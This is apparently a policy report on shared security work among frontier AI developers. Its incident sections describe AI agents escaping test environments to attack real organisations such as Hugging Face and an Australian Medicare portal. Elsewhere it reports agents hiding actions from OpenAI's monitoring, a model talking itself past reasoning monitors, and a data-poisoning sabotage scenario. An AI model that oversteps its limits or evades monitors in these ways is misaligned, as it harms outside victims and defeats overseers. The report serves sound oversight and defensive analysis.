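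A shared responder could not have prevented the attack, because no outsider could see the warning signs. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. Part of the failure was therefore that these guardrails did not cover the activity, which OpenAI could have fixed without new technology or outside help. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that the company's account leaves open what standards the rest of the industry should adopt.

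The review that followed was unusually open. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for the analysis, over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark.

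The investigation by Wijk and colleagues does not cover the coordination between the two companies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of events between 7 and 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give their scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end on the last day of the attack, before the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models did in both networks. CrowdStrike was working with OpenAI as an adviser, and its check covered the facts of the attack.

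METR has since called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it. A shared body could appoint these researchers and set the dates, so that the company under investigation would not decide what they investigate.

### Closed models and forensic work

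Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of the Hugging Face incident, "Closed AI blocked essential forensics." He also said that an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, helped contain the intrusion. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes him and confirms that Hugging Face used an open model before OpenAI's security team got in touch.

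The claim is plausible. An investigator has to ask what a malicious command does, and a model's safeguards may mistake the question for an attacker's. But Huang gave the episode as the reason for founding an alliance that promotes open tools, and Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models. At most, the episode suggests that closed models with their usual safeguards can refuse legitimate work during an incident. Developers could approve investigators in advance to use versions that refuse less, and a common body could keep the list.

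Refusals aside, an open model is worth keeping ready because investigators can run it on their own machines without sending the evidence to anyone else. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to an OpenAI model, it would have given them to the company whose agents had just attacked it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia apparently did not. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of this agency, which pays out Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI reportedly discovered the access in August and sent its notice in September to an inbox that few people read. According to TechRadar, the notice came 84 days after the access.

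Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, it had six days left to save its logs from the day of the access, and a notice can easily sit unread for that long. Other developers have been slow too. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

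A common responder could have fixed the last part of the Medicare failure with little effort. It could keep a tested list of security contacts at governments and large organisations, and count a notice as delivered only when a person confirms receipt. If nobody had replied within a few hours, it could have called Australia's national cyber security centre. Large organisations can help by publishing an address for such notices and making sure someone monitors it.

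A common body could have done little about the rest of the delay. More than a month passed before OpenAI knew of the access, and a common body without access to OpenAI's logs would have known even less. It also could not have passed on a notice that OpenAI had not yet decided to send. Members could agree to tell the common body about any suspected access to an outsider's system within, say, 24 hours. OpenAI would then have reported the Medicare case to a body that had no reason to delay passing it on.

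### Lending responders

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. Researchers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but many sites had disconnected from the network and could not receive the emails explaining the fix. The US Defense Department's research agency then funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University so that people would know whom to contact in the next emergency.

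CERT/CC mostly coordinates, and leaves software companies to write their own repairs. When someone finds a flaw that affects several companies' products, it brings them together and normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not they have finished the repair. Competitors accept the arrangement because CERT/CC sells no rival product, and the deadline stops the slowest company from delaying the others. AI developers could also use a neutral coordinator and a deadline for flaws in their models, though 45 days would be far too long to wait when an agent is already inside a stranger's network.

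American electricity companies go further and lend each other workers. After a storm, a utility asks its neighbours for repair crews, directs the crews' work and pays their costs, on terms the companies agreed beforehand. Tens of thousands of workers helped restore power after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The industry later set up a similar programme for cyberattacks. Its members sign a confidentiality agreement, and each decides whether it can spare anyone.

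The terms would transfer well to AI companies, but sharing crews would be harder. Utilities mostly serve separate territories, so a line worker from Ohio learns nothing in New Jersey that would hurt the company he is helping. An OpenAI engineer who spent a week in Anthropic's training systems might learn a great deal that could hurt Anthropic. A storm also usually leaves some utilities undamaged and able to help, whereas an attacker can hit all six developers in the same week, when none of them will want to lend its best people. Developers could more safely borrow staff from security firms, or second engineers to the common body for a year or two and keep them away from product work for some time afterwards.

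Developers need few shared responders as long as incidents are unrelated. Suppose each of six developers needs outside help once a year, for three weeks. The average load is 6 × 3 ÷ 52 = 0.35 cases at a time. If incidents arrive at random and a company that finds every team busy goes elsewhere, the chance of finding a single team busy is 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 26 per cent. With two teams, the chance that both are busy is about 4 per cent. If a campaign targets every member at once, the members need an agreed order of priority, and the fairest is probably to help first where the intruder is still active and close to the model weights.

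### Exercises

Developers have published very little about practising incident response together. CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, in which people from government and industry talked through an invented case. More than 50 people attended the first, at a Microsoft site in Virginia. CISA used the results to write a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents, which it published in January 2025. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum do not appear to have announced a joint exercise of their own. NIST is setting up a group on AI incident management that may hold tabletop exercises, according to MeriTalk.

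A useful exercise can be simple. On a Sunday, a coordinator could write to the address each developer gives to outsiders, say that one of the developer's agents may have entered a hospital's network, and time how long it takes to hear back from someone who can stop the agent. A harder version would give one company the victim's logs and another the agent's records, without telling either who has the other set.

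## What access a common body needs to models and weights

The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days on OpenAI's premises, working mainly from records of what the agents had done. Most of the jobs that suit a common body need less access than that. A team can pass on warnings, write detection rules and check suppliers without access to a model, so a developer worried about the security of its weights can still take part in most shared security work.

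### Six tiers of access

| Tier | What the outsider gets | Shared work that needs it | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Addresses, file fingerprints, account patterns | Threat intelligence, detection rules, supplier checks, coordination of vulnerabilities and incidents | That someone had an incident, and perhaps who |
| Redacted records | Logs and documents without names or trade secrets | Remote forensics, comparison of break-ins at several companies | Parts of how the company monitors its systems |
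| Supervised viewing | Full records, on the company's premises and computers | Difficult forensics, reviews after an incident | Whatever the visitor remembers |
| Use of an unreleased model | Answers to questions, but no copy | Tests for dangerous abilities | What the model can do, and answers for training an imitation |
| Use of a model without safeguards | The same, with few or no refusals | Measuring the worst a model could do, rerunning an agent after a control incident | A working tool for attackers while the access lasts |
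| Custody of weights | The file itself, or the keys to it | Shared storage | The model, permanently |

Developers need to grant the last three tiers only when an outsider has to test the model itself or store it. Even testers who try to break into a company's network don't need real weights, because the company can put a dummy file of the same size on the same kind of server and see whether they can steal it.

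Forensics after a suspected theft is almost an exception, because the server being examined may hold the weights. An employee can type the commands while the outside specialist watches the screen and asks for what she needs. This is slower, but no outside account ever has permission to read the weights.

Control incidents are harder because investigators who want to know why an agent broke its limits may have to rerun the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched off, to see whether it repeats the behaviour. METR, one of the two organisations that analysed the Hugging Face attack, has proposed a method for such investigations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes it as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. A supervised visitor can do much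 of that, so it makes sense to start with a visit and ask for the model only if the records don't explain why the agent broke its limits.

A reviewer can learn a lot from documents alone. To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

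A lower tier of access can sometimes expose more sensitive information, though. METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four classes, and puts the use of unreleased models and models without their usual safeguards in the second most sensitive class. Only information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents ranks higher. By that ordering, a visitor who only reads files under supervision may learn something more sensitive than a tester's access to a model. A company can't revoke that knowledge the way it can cancel a login, and a training method may take only three sentences to describe.

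### Use without a copy

Suppose a thief has stolen an unreleased model, and a hospital association wants to know whether the model could break into patient records. The common body sends a tester to the developer. Two managers approve her account, which expires after two days and only lets her send questions to the model and read the answers. Her connection carries at most one megabit a second, which is plenty for text. If she found a way to read the weights, copying a 2-terabyte file at that speed would take about 185 days.

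Developers already use most of these measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and allows only approved programs to run. Anthropic enforces the data limit through its network, so an intruder who took over the network equipment might be able to remove it. SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit.

Outside testers have long worked under tight time limits, though mostly because a release date was near. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, eight days for tests of GPT-5.5 by the biosecurity group SecureBio, and less than a week for two organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such short tests are a poor basis for judging a model as a whole, but they are better suited to a narrow question that comes up during an incident, as in the hospital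 case.

Investigators rarely need a model with no safeguards. OpenAI lets vetted defenders use GPT-5.5 Cyber, which refuses fewer security tasks than the ordinary model. OpenAI did not intend it to be much better at hacking. A common body's responders could ask for access on the same terms.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Confidential computing is for cases where someone else owns the machines. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. Before sending anything secret, the developer requests a signed fingerprint of the software in the protected area from the processor. If it matches software the developer has inspected, the developer sends the decryption key, and the processor decrypts the weights only inside the protected area. A tester could then question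 the model on a common body's computers, and the body's administrators could not read the weights.

Confidential computing does not prevent distillation, since the tester still gets the model's answers, and a flaw in the approved software could let the weights out. It also protects better against a dishonest administrator working remotely than against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a homemade device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to recover secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors.

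Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its AI processors since the H100 generation, but protecting a whole frontier model this way, across many processors and at full speed, is a much larger job. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the measures the field should now pursue.

The study puts a tamper-proof weight module eighth. This would be hardware that holds the weights, has no command for reading them out, and destroys its keys if someone forces it open. Banks have kept encryption keys in similar modules for decades, but a key is a few dozen bytes long, while a frontier model fills terabytes and has to be in constant use. The study lists the module as something to design and build, so a common body can't plan around it yet.

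### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

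Until then, outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, objects that this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to do the earlier testing itself and has since got some of that work from OpenAI, but its objection is still valid because the model mainly responsible for the attack was unreleased.

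In October, Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind, with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's staff may speak to them about other subjects as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. Other evaluators get much less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

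Anthropic likens the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is generous, because a bank can't choose or remove its examiner, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level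 access Altman promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

These arrangements mainly expose information. An evaluator learns what the company's unreleased models can do and where its monitoring fails, and at OpenAI also learns a good deal about training. An intruder who took over an evaluator's account would learn the same things.

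Evaluators who are given access may still be limited in what they can pass on. In November METR published a study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a project that began before the September pledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

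A common body would meet this objection all the time, because its reports would go to the companies from which the developer keeps its secrets. It could forward nearly all of the indicators it collected, but only a little of what it would learn by reading everything. For shared security, deep access is therefore worth having only where it produces a short answer that other companies can use, such as "yes, the stolen model can do this".

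Competing developers already trust the same outside organization with their models. In the first half of 2026, METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single risk study, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR is easier to trust because it sells no competing model and is funded by donations.

This kind of access can also be stolen. In March 2026 one of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw in an app on the server silently disabled the app's login. An intruder found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and used the key over three weeks to run about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations always use a great deal of computing and the developer had provided the computing free, so no bill arrived.

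In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same weeks, a bug made an internal database readable from outside. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive material had been included by accident. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR believes that no attacker obtained sensitive data in either case. METR had information barriers, but these protect sensitive data only if staff store it in the right place.

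### Developers testing one another's models

Competitors can also test each other directly. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they are now negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models. Each company may find weaknesses the other's tests miss, because their teams look for different things.

If companies test each other's public models, neither has to show the other an unreleased model, but the tests still carry risks. A company that sees a rival's questions can train its next model to pass them, and can also infer from them what worries the rival. The tester collects thousands of answers from a competitor's model, which from the outside looks like distillation. The contract would have to bar both companies from training on what they collect, and compliance would be difficult to check.

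Testing unreleased models this way would be much riskier, since each developer would learn how far along the other was. It would also raise the same antitrust problems as sharing plans for future products. A common body is better placed to do this testing because it can use questions from all six developers without telling them who wrote which, and can give each developer only its own results.

### Vetting and conflicts of interest

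In a 2024 study of model weights, RAND advised developers to reduce the number of people with access to them. Each outside responder given access increases that number. If 50 employees have access, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting to work for an attacker, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 4.9 per cent. Adding six outsiders with permanent access raises it to 5.4 per cent. If the six have access for only three weeks a year, together they add about a third as much risk as one employee.

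Requiring two people for any access to the weights helps far more. The chance that at least two of the 56 start working for an adversary is about 0.15 per cent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of the others', whereas an intelligence service that has recruited one employee will probably ask for an introduction to another.

Besides stealing a model, an insider could secretly alter it to serve someone else. *AI Integrity* warns of this threat and calls for tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect disloyal staff. None of the work that suits a common body requires changing a model or its training data, so outsiders' accounts should be read-only.

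A common body could ask to be included in the government vetting that Mitch and colleagues propose for developers. Security clearances would be especially useful because intelligence agencies could brief a few cleared analysts at the common body about a foreign intelligence service's methods, without having to find cleared people at every developer. The analysts could pass on only what the agencies released, so an engineer might be told to block something without being told why. A clearance covers only government secrets, though, and would not entitle the analysts to see a company's.

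Vetting doesn't deal with conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. A group of evaluators went further in an open letter, arguing against other significant business ties with the company. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A security firm would have the same problem if it supplied a common body's responders while selling monitoring software to one developer, since it might be investigating its own product's failure.

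An analyst at the common body may also work inside Developer A's systems in the spring and take a job at Developer B in the autumn. This is hard to prevent because most of the developers are in or near California, where the law voids nearly all agreements that bar someone from joining a competitor. An agreement among the developers not to hire the common body's staff would carry antitrust risk. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies over promises not to recruit one another's employees.

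In practice, the common body can limit what any one analyst learns by assigning each analyst to one or two developers and rotating them only after a gap. It can also tell a developer when someone who has seen its systems resigns. Confidentiality agreements still apply after an analyst leaves, but they are harder to enforce when the analyst remembers an idea than when they copy files.

### Shared high-security sites

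The best argument for giving a common body custody of weights is that a company acting alone may be unable to reach the highest level of protection, SL5. Gekker and colleagues warn that threats from states exceed what any single company can handle. If reaching SL5 took five years even with government help, a company that started in mid-2026 would finish in 2031. Six companies starting separately would compete for the same few specialists and ask the same agencies for help, which is a reason to build one site for all of them.

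Some proposals would use land belonging to the US Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Its larger sites already have guards, controlled entrances and staff with security clearances. In July 2025 the department selected four of them, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, for privately built AI data centres. It chose them mainly for their land and power supply, so the selection shows that data centres can be built on such sites but is little evidence of how secure they would be.

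An obvious objection to a shared site is that it would hold several companies' secrets, so a spy who got in would be close to all of them. The US Army built the Los Alamos laboratory on a remote plateau during the Second World War, fenced it and censored its mail, but several people who worked there still passed information about the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Fences and guards do little to stop trusted staff from leaking secrets, and more people would have a reason to be inside a shared site.

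A single site also can't protect a model that the public uses. Companies serve their popular models from many data centres, so a thief could steal a copy from one of those instead. The site would help protect models that never leave the company, such as versions without safeguards and unreleased research models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that protecting the riskier of these first could serve as a pilot for stronger security across the company. Researchers who have to fly to Idaho for every experiment will look for reasons to work elsewhere, and the paper warns against designs that ignore the people who have to work under them.

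If governments and developers do build such a site, the developers could share a fence, guard force, power supply and inspection of incoming equipment, while each kept its own building, network, administrators and keys. This would save less money than a single shared vault, and a corrupt guard could still let someone through the gate. But the guard could not decrypt anything, and no administrator would have access to more than one company's models.

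## How pooling concentrates risk, and how that can be limited

Any shared security body links companies that an attacker, a bad update or a disloyal employee could otherwise reach only one at a time, so it needs limits on how far one failure can spread. For example, separate keys and administrators for each company would keep one corrupt guard at a shared site from reaching every company's models. A shared body may also defend companies better than they can defend themselves. Whether that outweighs the added risk depends on what goes wrong and how many companies it affects.

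### Four dangers

A shared security body can be a more valuable target than any of its members. RSA, an American security company, made small devices that displayed a new login code every minute, and its customers used about 40 million of them. Anyone who knew a device's secret starting number could calculate its codes. In March 2011 an RSA employee opened a spreadsheet attached to a fake recruitment email, which let in intruders who stole data about the devices. Two months later someone used the data to attack Lockheed Martin, an American arms maker, which says it stopped the attack in time. The intruders probably broke into RSA only to reach the defence companies that relied on it. RSA offered to replace devices, and its parent company spent $66 million on the response in one quarter.

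A common body that kept reports on its members' weaknesses would hold similar secrets. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review in which METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers haven't checked the repairs. Attackers would put much more effort into stealing six such reports from one place than into stealing one.

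Correlated failure, where several organisations fail at once because they depend on the same thing, can happen without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Some customers had chosen to stay one version behind to avoid faulty updates, but that setting didn't apply to this type of update.

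Frontier developers already share suppliers, even without a common body. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz reports that friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, a workplace messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI also works mainly on Slack. He gives few details, but a flaw that exposed both companies' internal conversations would be serious even if they had never shared warnings with each other.

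An insider at a common body could betray several companies. Suppose the body employs 30 analysts, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting to work for an attacker. If each analyst has access to five companies, the body exposes an average of 0.15 companies a year. If each has access to only one, the average falls to 0.03. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also fear evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. In the METR and Redwood review, OpenAI had someone accompany the two researchers on site and gave them computers that never left the premises.

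Finally, companies with identical defences miss the same attacks. From March 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed one of these updates. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so most customers' defences accepted them as safe. The intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the attack only in December, after looking into why one of its employees seemed to have registered a second phone for logging in. That check caught the intruders because it didn't depend on the signature.

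A model's reasoning can mislead the AI monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found they would have missed an incident in which its Mythos 5 model published malicious software. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and this persuaded the monitors. Another Anthropic monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably catches such behaviour. If six developers all relied on monitors that read reasoning after the event, behaviour justified by the same bad argument might go undetected at all six.

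*AI Integrity* opens with a hypothetical scenario set in 2028, in which a few coding agents write nearly all new American software. Chinese intelligence corrupts the training data of one agent, which then plants flaws so rarely that they look like ordinary mistakes, and nobody notices for nine months. A shared security body that used a compromised agent like this to write its detection rules could send the same flaw to every member.

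### When pooling reduces harm

Suppose five companies each perform a security function alone, and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of a compromise. They could instead use a shared service with a 4 per cent chance of a breach that reaches all five.

| | Five separate functions | One shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised companies | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one compromise | 41% | 4% |
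| Chance that all five are compromised | 0.001% | 4% |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number hit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the separate companies' risks are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9⁵, and the chance that all five are is 0.1⁵. In the last row, harm is the square of the number of compromised companies, so two count as four units and five as 25. The expected harm for the shared service is therefore 0.04 × 25 = 1.00. For the separate companies, it is the variance of the number compromised plus the square of the average number, or 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

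Theft of weights fits the second row best, because a state that has stolen one frontier model already has most of what it wanted. In that row, the shared service is far better, at 4 per cent compared with 41.

Sabotage and outages fit the last row better. If one developer's safeguards fail, its customers can switch to another developer and the others can lend it staff, but neither is possible if all five fail on the same day. Under the squared measure, pooling would reduce the harm only if the shared service's own risk were below 2.8 per cent (0.70 ÷ 25).

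The assumed 4 per cent is optimistic because the shared service is a richer target. If each serious attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success and the service attracts three a year, its annual risk rises to 11.5 per cent. The expected number of compromised companies is then 0.58, higher than if they had stayed separate. The figures for separate companies are also optimistic, since real developers share suppliers and their risks aren't independent.

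The calculation also assumes that the shared service replaces each company's own function. Often it would add a second way in. A developer that hires a shared monitoring service still has its own administrators, and an attacker can go through either. If the developer's own risk is *p*, its total risk is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − 0.04).

To keep the total below the original 10 per cent, the service must reduce *p* below 6.25 per cent, which means removing more than a third of each company's own risk.

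Even at that point, the companies have fewer small compromises but an occasional large one. The expected number of compromises is 0.5 again, but the chance that all five companies are compromised together is 4 per cent, and the squared harm is about 1.38, nearly double what it was. Improving the companies' own security could not bring the squared harm back to 0.70, because the shared service alone contributes 1.00. This is a strong reason to prefer shared work that needs no access to members' systems, such as passing on warnings, because it gives attackers hardly any new way in.

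### One contractor and four developers

In 2026 a single contractor's mistake affected four of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The contractor was Irregular, the security testing firm. It has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*

The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did. Some models went beyond the exercise and attacked real organisations.

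| Developer | How it learned | Public disclosure | What its model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found the first three cases itself on 24 July | 30 July; a fourth case later | Broke into real organisations, and in one case published malicious software that 15 systems ran |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | Broke into a website with the same name as the fictional target |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in an outside company's service |
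| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Guessed passwords at one company and used credentials it found in public at two others |

Meta blamed the breach on a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular's spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular also confirmed the same cause for Google's three cases, which date from May.

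Anthropic's cases involved the same firm. Its July post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), names Irregular as the partner in the first three. The company's later assessment adds a fourth, from January 2026, and says that one partner built all four tests. The assessment doesn't name the partner, but given the July post it can only be Irregular. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) points out that two other well-known incidents that summer were separate, one in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the other the attack on Hugging Face.

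Irregular counts all this as one problem. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario whose fictional company happened to share a name with a real website. This fits OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. The malicious software, for example, had nothing to do with a company's name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a "shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*). He seems to be right. The cases share the open internet connection, which makes them a correlated failure with several sets of victims.

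They also missed the same problem. The connection was open in at least one test in January, and nobody noticed until Anthropic searched its records in late July. Anthropic admits that neither it nor Irregular knew, and that checking the connection beforehand or watching the logs live could have revealed it. Sabin's source says the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures, so each side could assume that the other had closed the connection. Irregular says the attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and that the logs of any hacking test are full of hacking. That explains why a person reading the logs might miss an attack, but a program could have tested the connection in seconds before each run.

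In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. The firm says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete such tests, which often involve thousands of simulations. A common body would face the same pressure if all its members wanted their models tested before release.

The developers' own secrets apparently stayed safe. Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems, and Anthropic ran its tests on machines that couldn't reach its sensitive systems. The harm fell on outsiders, and in one case a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The break-even calculation covers only the members, so it would have left out all of this harm.

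Having a common supplier did help pass on the warning. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). Four developers with four different testers would not have had this channel, and each might have made a different mistake. In-house testing can also fail, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test environment.

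The public waited much longer, with seven weeks passing between Anthropic's disclosure and Google's, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Google confirmed its cases only when a newspaper asked, and argued that they had caused no harm and didn't warrant disclosure, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026). In early August, Irregular refused to say whether it knew of more clients with the same problem. It later explained that it had timed its own account to follow its customers' statements. A common body would owe its members similar discretion, so its rules should specify when it must warn outsiders, whatever the members prefer.

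### Six remedies and their costs

A common body can most simply make itself a less attractive target by holding little data and deleting it early. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed a strict version of this for their tests of each other's models, in which each would guarantee not to retain the other's data. But old records are sometimes the only way to discover a mistake. Anthropic found its January incident in August, in transcripts about seven months old, and would probably never have found it if it had deleted them after 90 days.

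A member can keep the full records itself and give the common body only a short receipt for each job, which would be of little use to a thief. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests asking what version ran, which settings applied, who approved them and what changed, and the receipt could record the answers. If the common body finds a faulty setting three months later, it can then tell each member which of its jobs were affected.

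Giving each member a separate compartment limits a breach more than any other remedy. Each company's files sit on their own machines, with their own keys and administrators. Suppose the shared service still has a 4 per cent yearly risk of a breach, but nine breaches in ten now reach only one company. The expected squared harm falls from 1.00 to 0.14, well below the 0.70 for separate functions. If the service adds a way in, a company breaks even when its own risk falls to about 9 per cent, instead of 6.25. But analysts can no longer search everyone's files for the same intruder, which is much of the reason for having a common body. The members could share indicators between compartments and keep case files inside them. They would also have to check that the compartments don't all run on the same management software, because an intruder who took that over would be inside all of them.

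A common body can avoid standing credentials by using temporary accounts, as the on-call response team does. Orion was valuable to its attackers partly because many customers had given it permanent, powerful access to their networks. Temporary accounts slow the response to an incident, because someone at the company has to approve them, even at three in the morning. If the company keeps an emergency account in a safe for when that person is unavailable, that account is itself a standing credential and needs the strictest protection.

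A second supplier helps if the members divide themselves between the two. Suppose three companies use one service and two use another, and each service has an independent 4 per cent risk of being compromised. The expected number of compromised companies stays at 0.2, but the squared harm drops from 1.00 to 0.54, and the chance that all five are hit falls to 0.16 per cent. If all five companies use both suppliers, attackers gain another way into each company. Two suppliers also cost more, and each sees fewer companies, so each is less likely to recognise a campaign. The second may also be no better than the first. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, concerns three events in October 2026 involving another outside tester, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data.

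Outside testing is the best remedy for a blind spot, provided that the tester doesn't use the same methods as the common body. The tester should start with basic checks, such as whether a machine that is supposed to have no internet access can open an ordinary web page. Testing uses up hours in a schedule that may allow only 48, and it gives one more outsider detailed knowledge of the defences. The results must also be specific enough to check. Woodward complained that Irregular's account gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the firm had made them.

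As a last remedy, each member should be able to cut off the common body's access to its systems without asking permission, and to test updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to one computer in a hundred and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Waiting leaves members exposed when an update blocks an attack that is already under way, so they may want to accept urgent indicators at once and delay anything that changes how their software runs.

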